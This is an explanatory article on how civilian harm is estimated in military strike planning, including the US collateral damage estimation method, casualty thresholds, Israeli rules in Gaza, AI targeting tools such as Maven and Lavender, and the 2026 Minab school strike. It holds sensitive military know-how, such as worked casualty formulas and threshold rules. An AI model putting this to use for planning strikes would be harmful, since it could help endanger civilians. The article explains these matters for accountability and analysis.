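# Civilian harm assessment and its use in AI-enabled targeting and strike planning

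## What civilian harm means and where it enters strike planning

Civilian harm assessment is any estimate or finding, made before or after a military strike, of the harm the strike does to civilians. Planners forecast deaths and damage before an attack. Afterwards, analysts study imagery of the target, and investigators may look into reports of civilian deaths. Outside the armed forces, civil society groups document individual deaths, while epidemiologists estimate how many more people died in a war than would have died without it. The figures often differ widely, partly because the people who produce them count different things.

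Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, and figures on civilian harm could also be used with these systems. A developer might train a system on the figures so that it learns to avoid recommending strikes that kill civilians. An auditor might instead withhold the figures from the system and use them to check its record. How well either approach works depends on what the figures measure.

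### Direct and indirect harm

In a hypothetical strike, the target is an electricity substation that feeds an enemy headquarters. An apartment block with 40 registered residents stands next to the substation, which also powers a pumping station that serves 100,000 people.

Direct harm is the death, injury or destruction that the weapon itself causes, through blast, fragments or a collapsing wall. Here it affects whoever is nearby when the weapon lands. The number of people nearby may be well above or below 40, because a register of residents doesn't show who is home on a given night.

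Indirect harm, also called reverberating effects, comes later, from the damage a strike does to services people rely on. When the pumps stop, families draw water from worse sources, and some people fall ill days or weeks later in districts far from the strike. The number of people exposed is 2,500 times the number on the apartment register, so if one in 2,500 of them died from lack of clean water, the death toll would equal the number of registered residents. Whether the actual risk is close to that depends on backup power, repair times and the health of the population. Indirect deaths are also much harder to attribute to a strike than the death of someone found under rubble beside a crater, because a child's death from diarrhoea three weeks later has several possible causes.

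### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how parties to a conflict may attack. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept the core of these duties as customary law.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A substation is ordinarily civilian property, but it becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. This is why the headquarters matters in the example.

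Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law has no formula for weighing the two. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time. The death toll alone therefore cannot settle whether a strike was proportionate, because a reckless strike may kill nobody by luck and a lawful one may kill many people whom no one could have known were there.

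Precautions are practical steps such as verifying the target, choosing a method and time that reduce the danger to civilians, warning people where possible, and calling off the attack if the facts change. States agree on the outline but disagree on the details. For example, NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) directs planners who can gain a similar advantage from several targets to choose the one with the least risk of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph as drafted.

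The first two duties correspond to two ways a strike can kill civilians. In a misidentification, the attacker mistakes a civilian person or place for a military one. In the other case, the attacker hits the right target but also harms civilians nearby. If an analyst had listed the apartment block as a barracks, even an excellent forecast of blast damage would not have saved the residents, because planners would have counted them as soldiers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 as a misidentification.

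### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise strikes as a repeating cycle. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a US targeting doctrine, divides this cycle into six phases, which in practice overlap and sometimes run at the same time.

The cycle begins with a commander's objectives. Analysts then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. The substation would enter the process because it supplies power to the headquarters that directs the enemy's forces. At this stage nobody has forecast casualties, but someone has already recorded what the substation is and whom it serves, and every later estimate depends on that record.

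The next stage is checking the target, first through vetting and then through validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies review whether analysts have characterised the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of potential dual use (both military and civilian), because reviewing every target would take analysts away from the risky ones. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' findings. Validation tests whether the target meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own instructions on when it may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. This stage should catch misidentified targets, but it measures civilian harm only crudely, by sorting objects into those the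 force may attack and those it may not.

Planners make the first numerical forecast in the third phase, when they match weapons to targets. This collateral damage estimate predicts harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target, which for the substation would mostly mean the apartment block. The doctrine also calls for planners to identify "higher-order effects", which seems to cover effects on the pumping station. Its examples are diplomatic and public-relations consequences and the cost of restoring damaged infrastructure after the war. They don't include illness among people without water, but the wording allows planners to consider it.

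In the fourth phase, the estimate goes to the commander, who weighs it against the expected military gain. Forces may set a casualty threshold, an expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision will not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process". But *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that numerical logic already tends to overshadow humanitarian concerns, and that the speed and scale of AI tools could make this worse.

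Before the strike, crews and controllers must confirm that the target is what the file describes and that circumstances have not changed. For targets that appear at short notice, staff complete the whole sequence in much less time. The same general standards apply, but the doctrine allows planners to attack such targets with less detailed knowledge of them.

The last phase is assessment. Its outputs include battle damage assessment, which is the military's judgement of the physical and functional damage to the target, and a separate assessment of collateral damage. The phase excludes all other higher-order effects after the strike. In the substation example, an analyst who finds that the headquarters has lost power will report functional damage, and the outage will count as a success, but the phase's outputs won't include its effects on 100,000 water users. If a resident or a journalist later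 reports deaths, the force may open an incident assessment, an inquiry into whether the harm happened and who caused it.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends targets for the people who approve strikes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, groups the functions of these systems into describing, predicting and recommending. A system may flag relevant images, forecast where troops will move or nominate a target, but need not do all three. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that some systems may calculate the collateral damage an attack would cause.

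An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

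How much that human step protects civilians is disputed. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which can lead a reviewer to approve passively. The same system can also be of either kind, depending on its setting. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself.

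Lavender, an Israeli system, is the best-known case. Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025) cites Human Rights Watch's description of Lavender as using machine learning to score Gaza residents by the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. The Israeli military says that officers also follow manual procedures and may not rely solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender's database. One officer who used it told *The Guardian* that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Both statements could be true, since a formal requirement for human review does not determine how long the review takes. One officer's account does not establish how typical his practice was.

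By 2026 AI had become a routine part of some large air campaigns. Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military had used AI more in its war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. According to his sources, the military used tools including Anthropic's language model Claude, alongside software such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, to sift intelligence and flag possible targets. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran US Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, claimed that the command's system could handle more than a thousand targets a day. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many teams work in parallel, so the average is not the time anyone spent on a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans, not AI, make the lethal decisions.

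AI is used unevenly across the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun thought in 2025 that AI support for setting a commander's overall objectives was more aspiration than fact, but they found reports of AI being used to nominate and track targets. Albergotti reports that the US military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites come largely from lists that people have built up over decades. A substation would be a fixed site. Fully autonomous weapons are used more narrowly. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross describes their use against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent, and warns that these limits are loosening.

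Outsiders often cannot tell whether AI played a part in a particular strike, and sometimes the military cannot either. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that when the US Department of War was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it could not determine whether AI had been used. This seriously hinders any audit, because auditors can learn little about a piece of software from even a perfect count of the dead if no one logged where the software was used.

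### Learning from labels

Many of these systems rely on machine learning, which the ICRC describes as a system learning patterns from data and using them to carry out a task. In the most common form, the data are past cases, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict.

Suppose a developer wants a model that estimates the chance that a proposed strike will harm civilians. For each of a set of past strikes, she records features such as the hour and the population nearby, along with a label, "civilian harm" or "no civilian harm". The model produces a probability of harm, *p*, for each strike, and a formula gives a larger penalty the further that probability is from the label. A common choice is −ln(*p*) when the label is "civilian harm" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "no civilian harm". If *p* is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.11 for a "no civilian harm"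 label and about 2.30 for a "civilian harm" label. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. The quantity that training raises or lowers, here the average penalty, is the training objective.

Training fits the model to the label, whether or not the label is correct. If the substation strike kills three people in the apartment block and no one reports it, the file will read "no civilian harm", and training will push the model's estimate for similar strikes from 0.1 towards zero. The model therefore estimates the chance that someone will record harm, which equals the chance of harm only if the records are complete. A label drawn from the military's own post-strike assessment would also leave out the water users, even if the analysts were careful.

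A model that identifies targets has a similar weakness. Its training labels record whom or what people earlier judged to be military, so it can reproduce their misidentifications. Keeping harm records out of training and using them only to audit the system does not solve the problem, because the audit will miss any death that the records omit.

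## Target records, no-strike lists and the Minab school strike

An analyst usually judges a place to be military long before a strike and records that judgement in a database. Planners, lawyers and software may rely on the entry for years, so if it is wrong or out of date, they all start from the same mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US officials speaking anonymously have attributed the error largely to this kind of faulty database entry.

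### How a site enters a target database

Analysts build target lists well before a war. When they find an installation abroad that might matter in a conflict, they open an entry with its coordinates, a category such as barracks or fuel depot, and a description of what happens there. Most entries serve as reference and never lead to an attack. If planners later want to strike the site, they assemble a fuller file, with imagery and the reason its loss would hurt the enemy, and submit the site for vetting and validation. A site that passes goes on a target list. US doctrine also has a list of restricted targets, which forces may attack only under stated conditions, such as at night or with a particular weapon.

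Former military leaders told Albergotti that the target in Minab was probably "deliberate", meaning that planners chose it in advance. The site was a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the target list that would have included the compound, and military lawyers review that list.

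Entries in a target list compiled over decades can go out of date. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one listed site in a thousand changes from military to civilian use each year and nobody updates the list. After seven years, about seven entries in every thousand would be wrong (1 − 0.999⁷ ≈ 0.007), and a force that attacked a thousand listed sites in a day would attack about seven of them in error.

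Part of a site can also change while the rest stays the same. One entry may cover a whole compound, so if someone walls off a corner and opens a school there, the entry is still correct for most of the buildings. To protect the school, an analyst has to notice the change and split the entry in two.

### No-strike lists

The no-strike list covers places protected by the law of war or the force's own rules, and planners may not propose anything on it as a target. Analysts compile the list from maps, imagery and local knowledge, and aid organisations sometimes submit their clinics' coordinates to be added. Planners also consult the list when they study a lawful target, because a hospital across the road affects which weapon they can use. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. A commander may then remove it from the list, though the rules on proportionality and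 precautions still apply.

The no-strike list only helps places that somebody has put on it. A clinic that opened last month in a rented house has the same legal protection as an old city hospital, but planners may not know it is there. Additional Protocol I partly addresses this by requiring an attacker who doubts whether a school is contributing to military action to presume that it isn't. But the rule only applies if the attacker has a doubt, and an officer whose file describes a Guard facility, with nothing to contradict it, may not have one. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

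### Rechecking a record before a strike

Forces try to catch outdated entries by rechecking targets. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would have checked in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike that the targets were legitimate. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would commonly have asked for a closer check with computer vision software, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The experts he interviewed did not know whether anyone had requested this check for Minab.

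The software is good at finding changes, but under this procedure it is used only after someone suspects one. Albergotti points out that reviewers who have outdated information and don't compare new images with old ones have little reason to doubt an entry. They therefore also have little reason to request the comparison. A force could instead run the comparison on every target, but it would then have to deal with many false alarms, because people often put up walls and new roofs, and few of these changes mean that a barracks has become a school.

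Some of the useful evidence about Minab came from sources other than imagery. Albergotti reports that Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings, and a simple internet search might have been enough.

### What Maven Smart System adds

Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for bringing such sources together. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Democracy Now! reports that Google withdrew after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, and the data company Palantir took over. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, compares the display to "Google Earth for war". It shows a map covered in dots, each with information such as the coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile.

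Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff plan a strike in one program. It can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them, down to munitions and fuel. Language models such as Claude summarise documents for it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

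Software can combine sources without checking them against each other. Suppose one input lists a site as a Guard facility, while another holds an analyst's note about a new wall and a football pitch. Software that joins the two by location can show both to anyone who clicks on the site's dot on a map. But it will warn of a conflict only if its developers built a function to look for one, and it can't show the note at all if the note is in an unconnected system. The dot may also look more certain than the old record behind it, particularly if the display doesn't show when someone last confirmed the record.

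### How the school became a target

Most public information about the targeting of the school comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg published a detailed account in September 2026, based on information from more than two dozen current and former US officials, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises it at length.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of the Guard compound. Commercial satellite images showed that by about 2017 the school had walls and entrances separating it from the military area. Images from the following year showed brightly painted structures, a football field and assembly areas. This is the firmest part of the account, because other people can examine the same images. According to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*, lawyers for the victims' families told the court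 that the school had operated since September 2015 and had 403 pupils and 36 staff at the time of the attack. Those are one party's claims, and the US defendants did not appear to contest them.

Officials told Bloomberg that a US analyst noted changes to the site in 2019. The analyst's notes went into a system separate from the main database that the military used for targeting, where the entry continued to describe a Guard facility. The officials' account does not make clear whether the analyst explicitly said that the site had become a school.

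The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting staff relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery seven years old in February 2026 would date from around 2019, by which time the walls had been up for about two years and the football field was visible from above. Either the images were somewhat older than reported, or the school was in them and nobody recognised it. The second explanation would fit Albergotti's report that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite imagery. Newer images would have solved the first problem but might not have solved the second.

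The pace of the opening attack left less time to find the mistake. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising them, according to Hindustan Times. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and checking whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the inquiry as saying that Maven helped staff do much of this in minutes before the attack on Iran. If a careful check took one analyst two hours, a thousand targets would need 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. At five minutes each, they would need about 83 hours, or roughly ten shifts, but an analyst is unlikely to find a seven-year-old note in another system in five minutes.

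Officials also said that no member of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which the department had cut, reviewed the site before the attack. These teams map the civilian surroundings of possible targets and look for less dangerous ways to strike. A team member with current images might have asked why a Guard facility had a painted playground, but a review would not necessarily have found the error.

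### The strike and its toll

The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor (cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but The Associated Press (2026) is certain only that at least one US missile was used. Early reports mentioned two strikes about 40 minutes apart, and survivors told the Tehran court about three successive blasts. Weapons analysts who examined fragments from the site identified a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Trump administration had at first tried to blame Iranian forces.

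Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Early press reports gave at least 175, and Iranian state media 168. In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that every figure came from sources tied to the regime and that the graves visible in satellite images did not match the claimed toll (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Zand also said that the school served the children of Guard naval personnel and called this evidence of human shielding. Even if she is right about the pupils' parents, the children were civilians, and the school was a civilian object unless someone was using it for military purposes.

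### Findings and inquiries

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council established in 2022, reported on 17 September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report is not legally binding. The experts called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. They also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring compound caused the damage, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

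The mission's account of the intelligence behind the strike differs from the one officials gave Bloomberg. The mission said that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials described an old database entry that nobody had corrected. Both could be true, since a report about a commander might have led planners to pick this entry from a long list. But an unverified report about a person is a failure of current intelligence, which better upkeep of the database would not have fixed. The mission also said that the US knew of a substantial risk that it was striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. Much of the evidence on what planners knew is presumably in the Pentagon's files.

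The Pentagon has not released those findings. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". An anonymous official later told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed its intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

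A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. This might not force a quick release, because the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon describes the work as unfinished. The cause of the strike was still undisclosed on 22 November, after the elections, according to an article in The Atlantic cited by 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

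### The dispute over AI's part

People began to suspect AI within days of the strike, and Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role. In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who had built the target list. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. An analysis described in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also pointed to outdated data and the targeting process, and a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in selecting the target.

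The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September did not dispute that people had left the entry uncorrected. They said some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Albergotti's sources were explaining where the bad record came from, while Bloomberg's were explaining why nobody stopped it. An analyst could be at fault for the record even if reliance on software contributed to the failure to stop it. Klare's report that Maven identified top-priority targets doesn't settle the question of fault either, because the system may have been ranking entries that people had written years before. Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight because it came six months later and some of its sources worked on the inquiry. But its sources were also anonymous, and officials under investigation have a motive to blame a contractor's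 software.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users can come to expect more of AI systems than the contracts promise. Palantir's defence is largely consistent with the officials' account. If Maven was never meant to find bad intelligence, staff who relied on it to do so left the intelligence unchecked.

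After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would rule the target out, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The addition suggests that Maven could not do this kind of check in February, or not as well, though it is not an admission of fault. Whether the function would have caught the Minab error depends on whether it could have accessed the 2019 note or newer imagery. The number of anomalies it finds is also weak evidence of how many errors it misses. If staff trust it to find every outdated entry, they may check less themselves, and the errors it misses could go through as the Minab entry did.

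### Why an estimate of nearby harm does not help

A collateral damage estimate would not have exposed the error in Minab. In simplified form, planners multiply the number of civilians in each building around the target by each person's chance of being killed, then add up the results. They can also count civilians who work inside a military target, if they know about them. But if the file describes a school as a Guard facility, planners would not know to count the civilians inside. By the families' figures, the estimate would have left out up to 439 people.

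Better modelling of blast or of nearby populations improves only the estimate of deaths around a target. Suppose that a force strikes 1,000 targets and correctly forecasts an average of 0.1 civilian deaths around each, or 100 in all. If one of the targets is really a school and 150 people die there, the true toll is 250, and the forecast has missed 60% of the deaths. The school strike may have had one of the lowest estimates on the list if the building stood behind a wall, apart from its neighbours. A casualty threshold would not have helped in that case, because strikes with low estimates are not referred to a higher commander.

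If a strike is aimed at a school building, a more accurate weapon reduces harm to the neighbours but makes the missile more likely to hit the school. If the UN mission is right that the school in Minab was the intended point of impact, the missiles went where planners had aimed them.

The mission's claim about a commander shows when an estimate of civilian harm would have mattered. If planners had known the building was a school and believed a commander was inside, they would have had to count the pupils and weigh their expected deaths against the military value of killing him. They could have done that only if someone had first corrected the entry.

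## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Once planners have the right target, they still have to find out how many civilians are near it. The apartment block beside the substation has 40 registered residents. If each has a one in ten chance of becoming a casualty (an invented casualty factor of 0.1), the forecast is four casualties. If another 90 people who fled fighting elsewhere are sheltering in the block, the forecast rises to 13, even though the weapon and the building are the same. A force can learn how a weapon behaves by testing it on a range, but it has to find out who is in a building before each strike.

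### The five levels of the US method

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the US procedure. Newer editions have replaced it, but the structure seems to be the same. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition from July 2024 and still teaches the method's five levels. To qualify, analysts take a five-day course and must score at least 80% on two exams. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain use the same material, so the method's strengths and gaps extend beyond US forces.

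Analysts work through the levels in order. At each level, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian or protected objects inside it. If they find none, they rate the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise they rate it "high" and move to the next level, which requires more detailed analysis and usually restricts how the force may attack.

| Level | What the analyst has to find out |
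|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Has someone positively identified the target, and do the rules of engagement allow an attack? Does it also serve civilians? What lies within a single, very wide radius meant to cover almost any conventional weapon? |
| 2. General analysis | Is anything still at risk if the force uses a guided weapon? |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Is anything still at risk from the particular weapon that planners propose? |
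| 4. Refined analysis | Given how the nearby buildings are made, can a different way of using the weapon protect them? |
| 5. Casualty analysis | How many civilian casualties should the commander expect, and who may approve the strike? |

A strike rated "low" can still hurt people. In the first three levels, the hazard area ends where a person standing in the open would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 100 people stood just beyond that line, the strike could seriously wound several of them and still be rated "low". The real risk would often be smaller, because the published distances are rounded up. At the fourth level, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, so they assess damage to buildings instead.

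Estimators confirm that someone else has identified the target, and stop if nobody has. They must also warn the commander of the extra risk if they have no imagery less than 90 days old. The imagery reportedly used for the Minab school was about seven years old, so it would have called for a warning, though the rule does not forbid a strike.

The substation would go to the fifth level even if nothing else stood near it. It supplies civilians as well as the headquarters, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff require a casualty analysis for every such dual-use target.

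### How the fifth level counts people

At the fifth level, analysts work from floor space instead of a register of residents. For each affected building they calculate:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

A regional table gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet in homes, schools, shops and other kinds of building, by day, by night and during events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1.0, which counts everyone in the affected part of the building as a casualty, or 0.25, which counts one in four. Analysts use 0.25 for some people indoors near the edge of the hazard area.

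Suppose the strike would affect all 20,000 square feet of the apartment block's floor space, and the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. With a factor of 0.25, the estimate is 20 × 2 × 0.25 = 10 casualties at night and five by day. If the casualty threshold is five, the analyst can rate the strike "low" only if it happens by day. The analyst then adds any workers inside the substation, at a factor of 1.0, and any civilians the enemy is known to be using as human shields.

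The calculation would omit the 90 displaced people unless someone knew about them. The table's densities are meant to be cautious because they reflect the maximum normally found in each kind of building, but that maximum is a poor guide to a block where three families share each flat. Analysts may replace the table's figure with current intelligence. With 130 people, the night estimate becomes 32.5, which they round up to 33. This estimate is better, but it remains reliable only while someone keeps watching the building.

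The forecast covers casualties, which in military usage normally include the wounded as well as the dead. The worksheet has no separate line for deaths, so a forecast of ten casualties could be right even if investigators later found only four bodies.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that analysts should never present the result as a precise "casualty count". Their procedure does not account for several sources of harm:

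- Passers-by, such as drivers and pedestrians, whose presence planners cannot predict with reasonable certainty.
- Weapons that malfunction or miss in unexpected ways.
- Secondary explosions, for example when a strike sets off a store of ammunition.
- Attacks with tank guns, aircraft cannon and some other direct-fire weapons, which do not require an estimate under this procedure.

Estimates of civilian harm only partly account for debris thrown up by a blast. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this debris has proved a significant danger to civilians in real operations, but they had not measured its effects. Analysts add separate casualty estimates for toxic plumes and for floods from broken dams, but the worksheet has no line for people who fall ill because pumps have stopped.

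For targets that appear suddenly, a forward observer or aircrew may make a quick estimate by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that creates more risk.

The most important omission is misidentification, as in Minab. According to a footnote in the procedure, which cites operational feedback, misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. The footnote gives no figures, and its claim is about the number of incidents, not deaths, and covers only incidents the military found out about.

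Outsiders have little evidence on how accurate the forecasts are. The method's data come from weapons tests, computer models and observations in combat, and the 2015 edition drew technical lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. That suggests some checking, but none of these statements includes a comparison of forecast and actual casualties. Defense Daily also quotes an argument that such a comparison could free commanders to strike without false concern about civilians where estimates run too high, and expose dangers they had missed where estimates run too low.

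Even a good record of predicting weapon effects would not show whether estimates of occupancy are accurate. Suppose analysts use the correct casualty factor for a building, 0.25, but count only 40 of the 130 people inside. They will forecast ten casualties instead of 33.

### Casualty thresholds

A strike below the casualty threshold still has to be proportionate. In the 2015 procedure, analysts compare the fifth-level estimate with the threshold in the rules of engagement. If the estimate is higher, the secretary of defense or the president decides whether to strike, unless they have delegated the decision. If the estimate is equal or lower, the rating is "low", so with a threshold of 20, a strike expected to cause 20 casualties would be rated "low".

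US forces reportedly had a threshold of about 30 civilian casualties for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when commanders wanted to make decisions quickly and locally, and of one in Afghanistan in 2009. The Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, objected, calling such a threshold a "forcing mechanism". Without one, she argued, nobody has to discuss before a campaign begins how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

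Her argument is plausible, but a threshold can also have the opposite effect. An officer who is permitted to risk ten civilians without asking anyone could come to treat ten as an allowance. This practical worry is separate from the legal objection to treating proportionality as a number.

A threshold also makes errors in occupancy more serious, because they can change who decides on a strike. Suppose the threshold is ten and the invented factor is again 0.1. With 40 people in the block, the forecast is four and a local commander can approve the strike. With 130 people, the forecast is 13 and a more senior officer should see the file. If planners have missed the displaced families, the file stays with the local commander and doesn't reach the senior officer, who might have asked for another hour of surveillance.

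A casualty threshold for each strike does not limit total civilian casualties. A force that carries out 500 strikes, each with a forecast of four casualties, should expect 2,000 in total, even if every forecast is well below the threshold.

### How Israel changed its thresholds in Gaza

The fullest public account of thresholds in a recent war is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation. It reports that the Israeli military's leaders issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel began. The order let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved a strike only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes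 risk up to five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more.

A second order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day, enough for 25 strikes that each endangered 20. Military officials described the figure as a precautionary cap, but Michael Schmitt, a West Point scholar whom the newspaper consulted, said officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the daily limit two days later, but limits on individual strikes remained. Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

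The rules later tightened. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer.

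The magazine +972 had published similar figures in April 2024. Its sources said the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative (Fortune, 2024) and more than 100 for a senior official (Common Dreams). The two investigations may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and checked the orders with officers who knew their content, so the main figure of 20 is fairly credible.

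These figures were limits, not averages. Common Dreams quotes an entrepreneur's calculation that if 20 civilians were killed for each target, about 95% of the dead would be civilians. The arithmetic is right, but that percentage would apply to the campaign only if every strike had reached the limit.

The Israeli military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, and called the conflict "unprecedented and hardly comparable to other theaters of hostilities worldwide". It said the scale of the Hamas attack, militants hiding among civilians and the group's tunnels all affected which precautions were feasible.

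Civilian harm also depends on the choice of weapon, and in the US method analysts are supposed to consider whether a different one would spare nearby civilians. In +972's account, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Israeli army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants. An intelligence officer said, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people." Officers told Kingsley that by November the air force was also running short of guidance kits. Under either explanation, a junior militant's neighbours could face more risk than a senior militant's.

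### What Lavender and Gospel do

Neither of Israel's two best-known targeting systems is mainly a tool for estimating civilian harm. Human Rights Watch describes one of them, Lavender, as scoring people by their suspected links to an armed group, while Kingsley describes it as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. These descriptions could both be accurate if the scores helped determine who was added to the database, but the public accounts leave this unclear.

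Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, cross-references sources such as phone conversations, satellite imagery and mobile signals. The Conversation, drawing on +972, says its main purpose is to identify buildings and facilities to bomb, which it reportedly does "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly monitored people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

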